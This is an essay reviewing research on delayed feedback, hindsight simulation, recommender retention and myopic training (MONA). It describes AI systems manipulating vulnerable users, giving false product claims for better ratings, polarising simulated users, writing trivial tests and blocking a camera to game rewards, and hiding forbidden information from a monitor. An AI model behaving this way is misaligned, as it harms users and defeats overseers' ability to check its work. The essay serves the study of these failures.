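Averages can hide such harm. When only 2 per cent of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from details about their lives and gave everyone else normal advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often rated the manipulative models no worse than the original. Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing safety data into the training barely reduced the behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another AI model to filter out problematic conversations worked better, but the trained model sometimes became manipulative in subtler ways.

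The simulated users were designed to be exploitable, and the descriptions of the vulnerable ones hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. So the experiment shows what a model can learn from training on ratings, but not how often models learn it in practice.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) ran automated classifiers on 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, to find those that might distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions. Even the most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average.

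Users may have approved for reasons other than the risky behaviour. The risky conversations were concentrated in personal subjects such as relationships, where people may give more generous ratings anyway. The classifiers also made mistakes, and the study covered only one company's assistant. But Sharma and colleagues found a similar weakness in a preference model, a type of reward model, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes gave the higher score to the more disempowering of two answers.

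Some of the conversations also contained evidence of what happened next. In about 50 cases, users sent messages that the assistant had drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives, and many regretted it immediately, using phrases such as "it wasn't me". In about 50 others, users came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories or other distortions and appeared to act on them, but most still held those beliefs when the conversation ended. Asking people for a second rating later would probably catch many of the regretted messages, but it would miss false beliefs that people never come to doubt.

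### Foresight and hindsight

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains why early ratings are easy to inflate. Someone who rates shopping advice before buying anything has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the advice itself affects that guess. An assistant can therefore earn a higher rating by making the user too optimistic. This is harder when users rate the advice after seeing the outcome, because they have less to guess.

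The paper compares two ways to value a conversation:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W(\cdot \mid z^W)}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, such as which features a television has, and $z$ is the user's state of mind after the conversation. $EU(s,z)$ is the user's expected utility from acting on $z$ when the world is in state $s$. The two values differ only in which beliefs about the world they use. Foresight value uses the user's beliefs, $b(\cdot \mid z)$, which depend on what the assistant said. Hindsight value uses the beliefs of a *world model*, $P^W(\cdot \mid z^W)$, a separate simulator of what happens next. If the simulator's information $z^W$ excludes the conversation, the assistant can't change those beliefs by what it says.

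Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the only one on sale doesn't have it. A suitable purchase is worth +1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the assistant answers honestly, the customer buys nothing, and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If the assistant falsely says that the television has 8K, the customer might be 90 per cent sure that it does and buy it. The foresight value is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the false answer gets a better rating than the honest one. A simulator with access to the facts gives the false answer a hindsight value of −1.

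The simulator doesn't have to be perfect. If it estimates a 30 per cent chance that the television has 8K, the hindsight value of the false answer is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so training still favours honesty. Liang and colleagues emphasise that the assistant has no incentive to distort the simulator's errors, since the simulator is separate and nothing the assistant says can affect it. But training can still exploit errors that are already there, so the simulator has to be right often enough. If it put the chance at 60 per cent, the false answer would have a value of +0.2, and training would reward it.

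### The training loop

Liang and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In the shopping version, it works as follows:

1. A simulated customer with a requirement, such as 8K resolution, asks the assistant about three products. The assistant can see the products' features but the customer can't.
2. The customer reads the answer and buys one of the products or none.
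3. The world model simulates the result, and the customer learns whether the product meets the requirement.
4. A simulated judge compares two of these interactions, including their outcomes, and chooses the better one.
5. Training makes the assistant more likely to give answers like those in the preferred interaction.

Ordinary training on immediate ratings omits the third step. In the main experiments, a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, acted as the simulated evaluator and the world model. Each of the three tasks (shopping, choosing restaurants and choosing online courses) had 10,000 training comparisons.

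True utility is easy to calculate in this setting. It is 0 if the customer buys nothing, −1 if the product they buy fails the requirement, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. For example, buying a suitable product at twice the lowest price scores 0.5.

After training on immediate ratings, an assistant based on Llama-2-7B had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true utility was −0.71, which means its customers would have done better to buy nothing. With hindsight training, true utility was 0.18. It was still 0.12 when the assistant's own small model served as the world model, although that model simulated outcomes less accurately.

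Those results come from an *online* training method, in which the assistant keeps generating new answers and learning from their scores. An *offline* method, which learns from a fixed set of comparisons, did less damage when trained on immediate ratings, with a true utility of −0.51. This is consistent with more search finding more ways to please the customer without helping, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

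### What people thought after learning the outcome

Liang and colleagues also tested their method on 200 people, using two versions of an assistant based on Llama-3-8B. In each of ten shopping scenarios, ten people used the version trained on immediate ratings and ten used the version trained with hindsight. Participants received a requirement, asked about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the assistant. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. All participants rated the assistant again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which was the study's measure of regret.

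| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Later rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared the two assistants by immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference. OpenAI's A/B test had the same weakness because it relied on ratings, preferences and usage patterns, which couldn't show whether the advice was good for people. For the assistant trained with hindsight, people who gave higher immediate ratings also tended to have higher true utility, but for the other assistant there was no significant correlation. Immediate ratings may therefore work fairly well as a check on an honest system but lose their value once a system has been trained on them, as Goodhart's law predicts.

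The differences in later ratings and true utility are large and, within these ten scenarios, very unlikely to be due to chance. But the 200 participants were split across the scenarios, with 20 in each, so the study provides less evidence about other products than its sample size suggests. Participants shopped to meet requirements the researchers had given them, and the assistant's replies were prepared in advance. Participants gave the "later" rating as soon as they learned the outcome, not after weeks of using a purchase.

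All the feedback in training came from a simulated judge, and the assistants were small models that are now well behind current ones. In the shopping task, the outcome depends only on a list of features and prices, so the simulator has very little to forecast. It would be much harder to simulate whether a medical decision or a difficult message to a friend will turn out well. The judge sees the conversation as well as its outcome, so it might still rate a charming answer too highly.

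There is some evidence that the benefits carry over to other tasks. On a set of tests for false statements, the Llama-3-8B model trained with hindsight on the shopping task averaged 0.50, compared with 0.44 before this training and 0.43 when trained on immediate ratings instead. Sycophancy and privacy scores also improved. The gains are modest, but it is encouraging that training on honest shopping advice affected these scores at all.

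Liang and colleagues also prove a limit on the error from ending a simulation early. If the simulation covers $N$ steps, its estimate of how much better one policy is than another can be wrong by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r - \underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\bar r - \underline r$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards in one step. Suppose that difference is 1 and the simulation lasts 50 steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the error is at most about 0.05. With a discount factor of 0.99, it could be as large as 60, when the true difference itself can't exceed 100. A simulation that is long enough for quick consequences may therefore reveal little about slow ones. The result also covers only what happens after the simulation ends and not mistakes the simulator makes along the way.

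The human study needs an independent replication, ideally with a current model, real purchases and several weeks between the two ratings.

### Asking real users again

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that collects users' ratings of their everyday chatbot conversations, first when a conversation ends and again after a related event. For example, if someone asked about holiday destinations, a booking confirmation by email can trigger the second rating request. The extension stores browsing data on the user's computer unless the user agrees to share it.

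Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, 71 of which led to a second rating. When participants' trust in an answer changed, it mostly fell, and they explained that they had checked other sources or looked at the options again. The change in trust was barely significant (p = 0.045), and because participants rated six qualities, one result of this strength could easily be due to chance.

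The study is more useful as a demonstration that the method is practical than as an estimate of how often people change their minds. Data collected this way would be incomplete, since more than half of the conversations had no second rating and the extension can't collect ratings of advice that never leads to a recognisable event. A related email also doesn't prove that the user followed the advice. Gebreegziabher and colleagues didn't train a model on the ratings, so it is still untested whether that would improve an assistant.

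### Recommenders that reward return visits

Companies that run recommender systems can observe some later outcomes, such as whether a user comes back, without asking anyone. Several have therefore added later behaviour to the scores that rank their content, and tested the change on millions of people.

Pinterest, a website where people save images and links called pins, has tried two versions of this. Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025), in *Save, Revisit, Retain*, added a prediction of whether a user would save a pin and then look at it again. The new ranking score is

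$$\text{score} = \sum_i u_i\,p_i \;+\; u_R\,p(\text{save and revisit})$$

where each $p_i$ is the predicted probability of an immediate action, such as a click or a save, and each $u$ is the weight that Pinterest gives to the action. The model learned from records of users who opened a saved pin again within seven days, or at least scrolled past it on the same day. The best results in offline tests came from giving revisits 1.27 times as much weight as saves.

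*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) bases rewards on what the user does during the rest of the visit. A pin earns credit if the user goes on to save, download or screenshot other pins, with more credit for actions that follow sooner. It loses credit if the user opens it and leaves almost at once. Another reward favours pins that interest users in something new.

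*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. The system uses reinforcement learning to increase the total number of clicks, substantial views, follows and paid gifts over all future contact between a viewer and a creator.

Wantedly Visit, a Japanese job-matching service, had ranked candidates for each recruiter by how likely the two were to match. The most popular candidates received most of the attention, while those with few matches often left. In *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable*, Ute, Ichimura and Saito (2026) raised the ranking of candidates who had recently received fewer than three messages from recruiters, if a match was reasonably likely.

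| Trial | Size and length | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Pinterest, revisits | About 12 million users per group, two months | Active users +0.10%, time spent +0.39% |
| Pinterest, rewards for later saves and downloads | 1.5% of traffic, 3–4 weeks | Weekly active users +0.1%, successful sessions up to +0.36% |
| Kuaishou, live streams on its Kwai app | Over 20 million users in the test group, July–October 2024 | Revenue +38.6%, weekly gift-givers +5.4% |
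| Kuaishou, short videos | 20% of users in the test group, November–December 2024 | Watch time +0.131%, weekly retention +0.021% |
| Wantedly Visit | About 20,000 users per group, four weeks | Odds of leaving −4.3%, not significant |

A successful session in the second row is a visit in which the user takes an action such as saving a pin or running a search. The percentage gains in retention are tiny, but companies with hundreds of millions of users care about them. In Pinterest's revisit trial, the number of distinct active users rose by 0.08 per cent, which is at most about 10,000 people in a group of 12 million.

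The revisit trial is good evidence that the new term increased activity over two months, but weaker evidence about why. Users who revisit saved pins sooner are more active over the following month, but Jiang and colleagues note that active people may just come back sooner. The trial avoids this problem for the ranking change as a whole, because Pinterest compared two groups. But the change also increased the number of pins people saved, so revisits may not be the reason they were more active.

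### Who gains and who loses

Wang and colleagues report that a launch at Pinterest initially went wrong. The company started to penalise pins that users opened for less than a second without doing anything useful afterwards. Overall results on the home page improved, but the company kept measuring and found that retention and engagement were falling among less regular users. The change had also reduced use of other parts of the site.

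Pinterest had wrongly assumed that a one-second look meant the same thing for everyone. Regular users became much more likely to take a useful action once they had looked at a pin for about a second, but less regular users did so after about half a second. Pinterest lowered the threshold for less regular users and adjusted the weight of the penalty. In the next month-long test, successful sessions rose by 0.16 per cent, and the trends in daily and weekly use were positive for both groups. A short test with a good average result would have hidden the harm to less regular users.

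Recommendations can also help one side of a market at the expense of the other. Recruiters at Wantedly might have seen worse candidates, so Ute and colleagues checked companies whose contracts ended during the trial. They found no evidence that more of them left because of the change. The estimated difference was 0.6 percentage points (p = 0.77), which implies a 95 per cent interval from about 3 points fewer companies leaving to nearly 5 points more, so the check couldn't rule out a substantial loss. Companies' predicted risk of leaving also did not change significantly.

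The effect on candidates is also uncertain, and could be a useful benefit or none at all. The odds of leaving were 4.3 per cent lower in the test group, and the p-value of 0.128 implies an interval from about 10 per cent lower to 1 per cent higher. Many candidates appeared to recruiters from both groups, which would tend to make any real difference look smaller. When Ute and colleagues counted only candidates who had appeared to one group, the estimate was similar but less precise. The original reason for the change was also only a correlation, and candidates who receive few messages may leave for reasons that more messages wouldn't fix.

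### Retention is still a proxy

Retention covers a longer period than clicks but still omits most of what people want from a service. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) gives reasons to doubt that switching to retention would change as much as critics of engagement hope. In company experiments, feeds ranked by predicted clicks, replies and similar actions typically had 1 to 9 per cent more daily users in the long run than feeds that showed the newest posts first. People also spent at least 10 per cent more time on them. A company that cared only about retention would therefore still rank largely by engagement.

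There is little public evidence for the range of 1 to 9 per cent. Cunningham cites experiments from 2020 in which showing the newest posts first reduced time spent by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram over three months, but the reported results did not include the effect on daily users. If the range is roughly right, choosing engagement ranking over a simple timeline affects retention at least ten times as much as Pinterest's revisit term did. This comparison is rough because the platforms and starting points differ.

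Rewarding retention protects some attributes that clicks omit. Cunningham reports that demoting clickbait and exaggerated headlines usually increased long-run retention. When YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising watch time in 2012, clicks fell at first but retention later rose. People can judge a joke immediately, but they only learn that a headline was misleading after clicking on it, and they may visit less often if headlines keep misleading them.

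But Cunningham also found that *sensitive* content, such as abuse, hate speech and extremely partisan politics, often keeps people coming back, and that demoting it often reduces retention. A company that replaced clicks with retention might therefore show less clickbait but have no reason to show less abuse. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the new proxy includes an attribute that the old one left out, but other omitted attributes still compete with it. A system that rewards return visits may even learn to create habits that users would rather not have.

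The Kuaishou live-stream result is the clearest example of this ambiguity. Revenue rose by 38.6 per cent (95 per cent interval 13 to 60 per cent), while the number of people giving gifts rose by only 5.4 per cent. If most of the revenue came from gifts, the average giver spent about a third more. Some givers may have enjoyed supporting creators they liked, and creators also gained followers. Other givers may have regretted the expense. The trial did not measure how people later felt about their spending, which would have been the equivalent of the second rating in Liang and colleagues' study.

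Pinterest's revisit term also changed which subjects people saved. Saves tended to increase in subjects with a high predicted rate of revisits, such as beauty and architecture, and to fall in others, including finance and health. That could be an improvement if people were saving health and finance pins they never used. But someone who has already acted on good health advice may have no reason to look at it again, and a score based on revisits would count that save as a failure.

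Between them, these trials measured repeat visits, time spent, saves, payments, new followers and whether companies renewed their contracts. Pinterest also found that people hid and reported fewer pins after it corrected the penalty for brief looks, which is some evidence that they were less dissatisfied. None of the main results measures whether people were glad they had spent the time, learned anything useful or had better lives. Surveys can address some of these questions, but they have their own problems. The trials ran for at most four months, so they can't show whether a small gain in retention lasts for years or eventually reverses.

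Companies publish successes more readily than failures, so the average effect of such changes is probably smaller than these results suggest. Wantedly's inconclusive result is an exception. Pinterest reported a failed launch, but as a step towards a version that worked. There is no way to know how many similar attempts companies have abandoned without reporting them.

### Waiting, predicting or simulating

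Waiting for the real outcome is the best choice when it arrives before the system changes much. Pinterest could wait seven days to see whether users returned and still have recent training data. If a company waited a year to learn whether people were glad of an assistant's advice, it would probably have replaced the model they were rating. Delayed outcomes are a poor source of training data if most of them describe versions no longer in use, or if the people who respond to a follow-up survey differ from those who don't. A survey that reaches only satisfied users, for example, will make the system look better than it is. A team can check for this by comparing the immediate ratings given by people who later responded with those given by people who didn't.

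If the outcome takes too long, the team can predict it from early signals, as with the surrogate index, but it must choose these signals carefully. Wang and colleagues found that clicks were associated with more activity later, but the association became negative after they adjusted for how many pins each user had seen. Predictions can also fill gaps in the data. Kuaishou could connect only 47 per cent of interactions to an earlier one between the same viewer and creator, so it trained a network to predict what the next interaction would look like. The estimated gain in revenue was 39 per cent with this network and 15 per cent without it, although the margins of error were wide.

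A company can check the predicted benefit of a new version by keeping some users on the old one and measuring the difference. If the predicted benefit rises each time the system retrains but the measured benefit doesn't, the system is probably learning to raise the prediction without improving the outcome. Pinterest's experience suggests comparing the two among occasional users as well as across all users.

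Simulation makes most sense when the real outcome would come too late or when letting it happen would hurt someone, as when a user follows bad medical advice. It also works before a product has any users. But simulated outcomes will be inaccurate wherever the simulator is wrong or lacks information, and a training run can repeat the same mistake thousands of times. One test is to simulate the outcomes with a different model. If that often changes which answer the judge prefers, the reward depends on which simulator is used. A more serious sign of trouble is that simulated outcomes keep improving while real users, asked weeks later, report no benefit.

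A company could combine these methods by training on simulated or predicted outcomes and following up with a small random sample of real users, whose answers it never uses for training. Those answers would be too few and arrive too slowly to be much use for training, but they could show whether the faster signals are still reliable. They would probably not reveal the harm to users in Sharma and colleagues' study who continued to believe the conspiracy theories they had discussed with the assistant, since those users would probably still rate it well a year later. To detect that kind of harm, someone has to check what the assistant said against the facts.

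## Choosing how far ahead the system should plan

Rewarding a later outcome gives a system an incentive to bring it about by any means it can find, including unintended ones. A feed rewarded for next month's visits can increase its reward by making its users easier to please. A coding agent rewarded for a month of finished tasks can benefit from spending its first hour obtaining extra permissions, which would be wasted effort if only that hour counted. Money, access and influence over the measurements help with almost any later reward, so they become more valuable to a system the further ahead it plans.

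This is the main objection to long-horizon objectives, but it doesn't apply to measuring long-term effects. A company can train a ranking system only on what happens in the current session, follow users for a year, and withdraw the system if it made them unhappy. People can use retention after a year to judge the system without making it an incentive, as long as training doesn't reward the system for raising it.

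### Ten sessions with one user

Imagine a recommender that will serve one user for ten sessions and aims to maximize engagement. In each session it shows option X or option Y. X yields 0.6 engagement every time. Y yields 0.5 the first time and 0.8 every later time, because seeing it once changes the user's tastes.

| Sessions the system counts | Always X | Always Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
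| 2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.7 |

A system that counts only the current session chooses X, and one that counts all ten chooses Y. Y is already the better choice over two sessions, so cutting the horizon from ten sessions to three would not change the choice. If the system discounts later sessions, it chooses Y at any discount factor above about one third.

Suppose that Y is a chess course. The first lesson is a little dull, but after it the user enjoys chess more than anything X has to offer. Or suppose that Y is a series of videos that make the user angry at some group of people, and that angry users click more. The engagement numbers are the same in both cases, so a system that maximises engagement treats them alike, and more engagement data wouldn't help it tell them apart. Asking the user isn't enough either, because the user might turn down the dull lesson before trying it, and after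 watching the videos will judge them by the tastes they created. Somebody has to decide which changes to a user's tastes are acceptable, perhaps those the user asked for or those that come from accurate information, and the objective has to reflect that decision.

A short horizon removes the system's incentive to change the user's tastes, but they can still change. The short-sighted system might show Y once while trying out new items. The user's tastes would then shift, Y would start to earn 0.8, and the system would keep showing it.

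### Recommenders that change their users

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines *user tampering* as a recommender manipulating people's opinions to increase their later engagement. Its formal test compares what a system has learned with what the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. If the two would ever recommend different things, the system is exploiting user tampering. The chess course also counts as tampering under this test, so the test can detect influence but can't determine whether it is bad.

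Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that shows each user 30 political articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. They assumed, based loosely on studies of social media, that seeing an article from the opposing side makes a partisan user more likely to click on articles from their own side. A standard reinforcement learning method learned to exploit this effect. With left-wing users, it used roughly the first quarter of the articles to find out what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on but which made them more partisan. In the second half, it showed them left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists in the simulation could not become polarised in this way, and the system showed them what they already preferred.

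The manipulative strategy earned little more reward than a crude rule that picked the first ten articles at random and then stuck with the source that had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because repeated training runs kept producing the manipulative strategy even though a safer one was nearly as good. The result also suggests that a company might be able to rule out manipulation without losing much reward, at least in a setting this simple.

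Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users who choose more predictably when they have certain tastes, which makes them easier to engage. The researchers scored each recommender by users' tastes at the time, by the tastes users had started with, and by the tastes users would have developed if they had seen random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender.

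| Recommender | Engagement by current tastes | By initial tastes | By tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Far-sighted, trained on all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted system got the most engagement, but it did so by moving users towards content that they would not originally have wanted. The short-sighted system moved them in the same direction, though less far. The system in the bottom row maximised

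$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\hat r_t(u_t) + \nu_1\,\hat r_t(u_0) + \nu_2\,\hat r_t(u_t^{\text{random}})\big]$$

where $\hat r_t$ is the engagement with the item chosen at time $t$, judged by current tastes $u_t$, initial tastes $u_0$ or the tastes that random recommendations would have produced. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ were both 1. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting loss of engagement as slight, but it was about 30 per cent compared with the unrestricted far-sighted system, which many companies would refuse to accept.

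In the ten-session example, this objective gives X a total of 6.0 + 6.0 + 6.0 = 18.0. If the user's tastes would not have changed without the recommender, Y gets 7.7 + 5.0 + 5.0 = 17.7, so the system chooses X. It would reject the chess course along with the angry videos. Carroll and colleagues accept this kind of error for the sake of caution. They treat a short list of changes as safe and flag everything else for a closer look.

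A company would have to estimate these scores before launch, using a model of its users. When Carroll and colleagues trained such a model on simulated records, it ranked the recommenders correctly but understated the problem. It estimated the far-sighted system's score in the right-hand column at 2.05, when the true value was −1.09.

All of these results come from simulations whose designers decided how users change and made some changes benefit the system. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice. The deployed systems described in earlier sections provide some evidence. Google's advertising experiments showed that people's habits do shift in response to what a system shows them. Kuaishou's live-stream recommender has the kind of long-term objective these researchers worry about, but its trial couldn't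 show whether the system had changed viewers' tastes or had only become better at serving their existing tastes. Comparing long-exposed users with newly exposed ones, as Google did, could help answer that question for recommenders.

### Incentives that a short horizon only hides

Setting the discount factor to zero doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive *hidden* if some behaviour would improve a system's performance but the system learns as if that behaviour wouldn't help. Changing the training method can reveal the incentive, even if the objective stays the same.

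In one test by Krueger and colleagues, a learner plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting adds 0.5 to the current reward and takes 1 away from the next. A learner that maximizes only its current reward should always defect, and ordinary learners of this kind almost always did. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, giving up reward now for more later, although each one still learned only from its immediate reward.

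In the ten-session example, suppose a company runs a hundred copies of the short-sighted recommender and a few happen to show Y. By the tenth session, those few are earning 0.8 and the others 0.6. If the company then replicates the best performers, more copies will show Y, even though none of them planned ahead. A company that tests many short-sighted ranking systems and keeps whichever has the best retention may be doing much the same thing. Krueger and colleagues didn't study that case, but the possibility is a reason to check how a version improved retention before launching it.

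In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, population-based training made predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. The extra change appeared only among learners that were more than 60 per cent accurate, so a test on a weak system could miss it. They also tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner would benefit from its own earlier actions. This worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender simulation.

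Carroll and colleagues also point out that having no incentive to change people's preferences is different from having an incentive to preserve them. A system that tried to preserve preferences might hide a good argument from a user because the argument could change the user's mind. Scoring a recommender by users' initial tastes creates some incentive to preserve those tastes, which is why they don't recommend using that score alone.

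### Leaving the foresight to an overseer

A system can take account of the future without searching for ways to control it if somebody else does the forecasting. This is the idea behind *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*, or MONA, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy $\pi$ whose action in each situation $s_i$ maximises the current reward plus the expected later ones:

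$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{\pi}\Big(r(s_i,\pi(s_i)) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,\pi(s_j))\Big]\Big)$$

MONA replaces the sum of later rewards with an overseer's judgement:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_{\pi}\big(r^{I}(s_i,\pi(s_i)) + r^{A}(s_i,\pi(s_i))\big)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the *approval*, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer can take a long time over this estimate, or ask the system to explain its action, but must not base the estimate on the action's actual outcome.

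In the ten-session example, an overseer who thinks the chess course is worthwhile might give its first lesson an approval of 0.2. Y then scores 0.7 against 0.6 for X, and the system shows the lesson. If Y is instead the angry videos and the overseer gives them no approval, Y scores 0.5 and the system chooses X. The overseer's judgement distinguishes the course from the videos, which the engagement figures could not do.

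Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system trained this way has no incentive to control later situations or rewards. It still has an incentive to make its current action look good to the overseer. MONA therefore does not stop an assistant from flattering the user in a single reply, and they recommend combining it with other methods for such cases.

The MONA paper compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same feedback for both. The only difference was whether later rewards influenced earlier steps. In the first setting, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. The resulting model earned a higher reward than the MONA model, but its code did worse on a separate set of good tests. In the second setting, a model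 reviewed loan applications in two steps. Ordinary training taught it to pass forbidden information from one step to the next without alerting a monitor, but MONA did not.

The third setting was a small grid on which an agent had to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a block go in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to put a block in front of the camera so it could score twice. With MONA, it learned to do the task as intended. Farquhar and colleagues also tried horizons between the two, letting the agent count the next few rewards before relying on approval. Longer horizons made cheating more likely. When the overseer's forecasts were poor, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but even with very poor forecasts, it performed well without cheating at some horizon.

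The programming result depended partly on the grader. In episode 43 of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, why the MONA model didn't write trivial tests anyway, since they were correct. Lindner thought that the language model grading the tests probably favoured thorough ones, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team hadn't run the experiment with a grader that scored correctness alone. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) describes the general problem, proving that rewarding individual steps reliably leads to the best final outcome only if every action that is best by the step rewards is also best by the outcome. A tie between a good action and a bad one is enough to break this condition, so an overseer must at least slightly prefer the good action, even without knowing what trick the bad one would make possible.

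### When the overseer can't see where a step leads

MONA makes it hard for a system to learn good plans that the overseer can't recognise. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that a system trained with MONA would have found such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn. Losing such moves would bring no benefit in Go, because the rules define winning perfectly. When a reward may be wrong, however, a baffling plan with a high score could be either brilliant or an exploit, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

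The loss may be smaller than this example suggests. Filan notes that Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they had seen it, and that many surprising moves by Go programs make sense after about ten more moves. Lindner finds it much easier to judge a research proposal than to come up with one. MONA is therefore limited to what overseers can recognise as good, which goes well beyond what they could have devised, though nobody knows how far beyond. To help find out, Filan suggests training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgements and seeing how much better than the amateur it becomes.

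A more dangerous failure is that approval can reward the first step of a harmful long-term plan, even though the training itself is short-sighted. Filan relates an objection from the researcher Richard Ngo, in which an AI writes the opening of a book. The overseer approves of it because they expect the finished book to sell well, but they don't realise that it would sell as propaganda for AI. They would have had no special reason to approve if they hadn't foreseen the sales, and would have objected if they had also foreseen the propaganda. The problem arises because the overseer predicts the result without understanding how the system would achieve it. Lindner agrees that this could happen but thinks training is unlikely to find such plans, and concedes that there is no general recipe for designing approval that avoids them.

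The risk grows as approval depends more on outcomes. According to Farquhar and colleagues, one of the safest methods is for overseers to ask whether a step would help them finish the task themselves, but this rules out many good plans. They expect it will often be better to ask whether the step looks useful if the system carries on. A prediction market might predict outcomes further ahead, but its traders could notice that a trick would work and bet on it without telling anyone why. In the loan task, when the researchers had a fixed model complete the review and used its result as the approval, the hidden signalling came back.

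That result points to a risk in training on simulated outcomes, which Liang and colleagues used to make shopping advice more honest. Simulated outcomes can expose a misleading answer, but in a task with many steps they can also reward a system for setting up a later trick. Training on them is easier to justify for single pieces of advice than for an agent that can influence how people will evaluate its later work.

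It is still unclear how well MONA works with an imperfect automated overseer. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined the data released for a neural network version of the grid task. In that data, the ordinary system cheated in 91.5 per cent of episodes, while MONA with a perfect overseer never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9 per cent of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with simple models trained on examples to predict intended behaviour and cheating. The best of the resulting systems also never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time.

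This is weak evidence about safety, because a system that usually fails has few opportunities to cheat. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most versions only once. Longer training might make the system competent or bring the cheating back. Heath concludes that the main difficulty is now building overseers good enough to learn from. That seems right, since companies have no perfect overseer available to them.

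### The case for planning further ahead

Some valuable work brings no benefit until later. A scientist may spend months building an instrument that produces no results until it is finished. A programmer may rewrite code that already works so that next year's changes will be easier. A system that counts only immediate results would skip both jobs.

Developers are trying to make agents better at long tasks. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) argues that reasoning one step at a time isn't planning, and adds a procedure that looks ahead, estimates the value of later states and revises earlier decisions. The procedure consistently improved long-horizon decisions across several tasks and models. *KLong* (2026) argues that aids such as better memory management help but don't improve an agent's underlying ability, so it trains agents for extremely long tasks. Both papers give reasons to want agents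 that can plan, but these reasons don't show that the reward must also depend on distant outcomes. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* also warns that stronger planners may exploit weaknesses in the models that evaluate them.

Short horizons also do harm. A coding agent that considers only its current task ignores the trouble that confusing code causes the next programmer. The short-sighted recommender in Carroll and colleagues' simulation changed its users even though it had no incentive to. Tuning learning rates with a short horizon slowed training badly, with no manipulation involved. A designer who chooses a short horizon for safety still has to account for these harms.

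MONA can remove some of the drawbacks of planning only a short way ahead. An agent could work on an instrument for months if its overseer understood why each step was useful, and an overseer who has to maintain the code can withhold approval from a confusing patch. But judging every step takes time, and an overseer who sees only the latest step may miss earlier evidence that changes its value. If the work is so unfamiliar that no overseer can judge the steps, developers have to choose between giving up some of the benefit of planning further ahead and trusting a measure of the final outcome.

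### Matching the horizon to the task

A long horizon is easiest to defend when the final outcome is well defined and the system can't influence how people measure it. Go is the clearest case, and tuning a learning rate also qualifies if the software has no access to the data used for the final test. In these cases, a surprising strategy that scores well is probably a good one, and a system with a short horizon would miss it.

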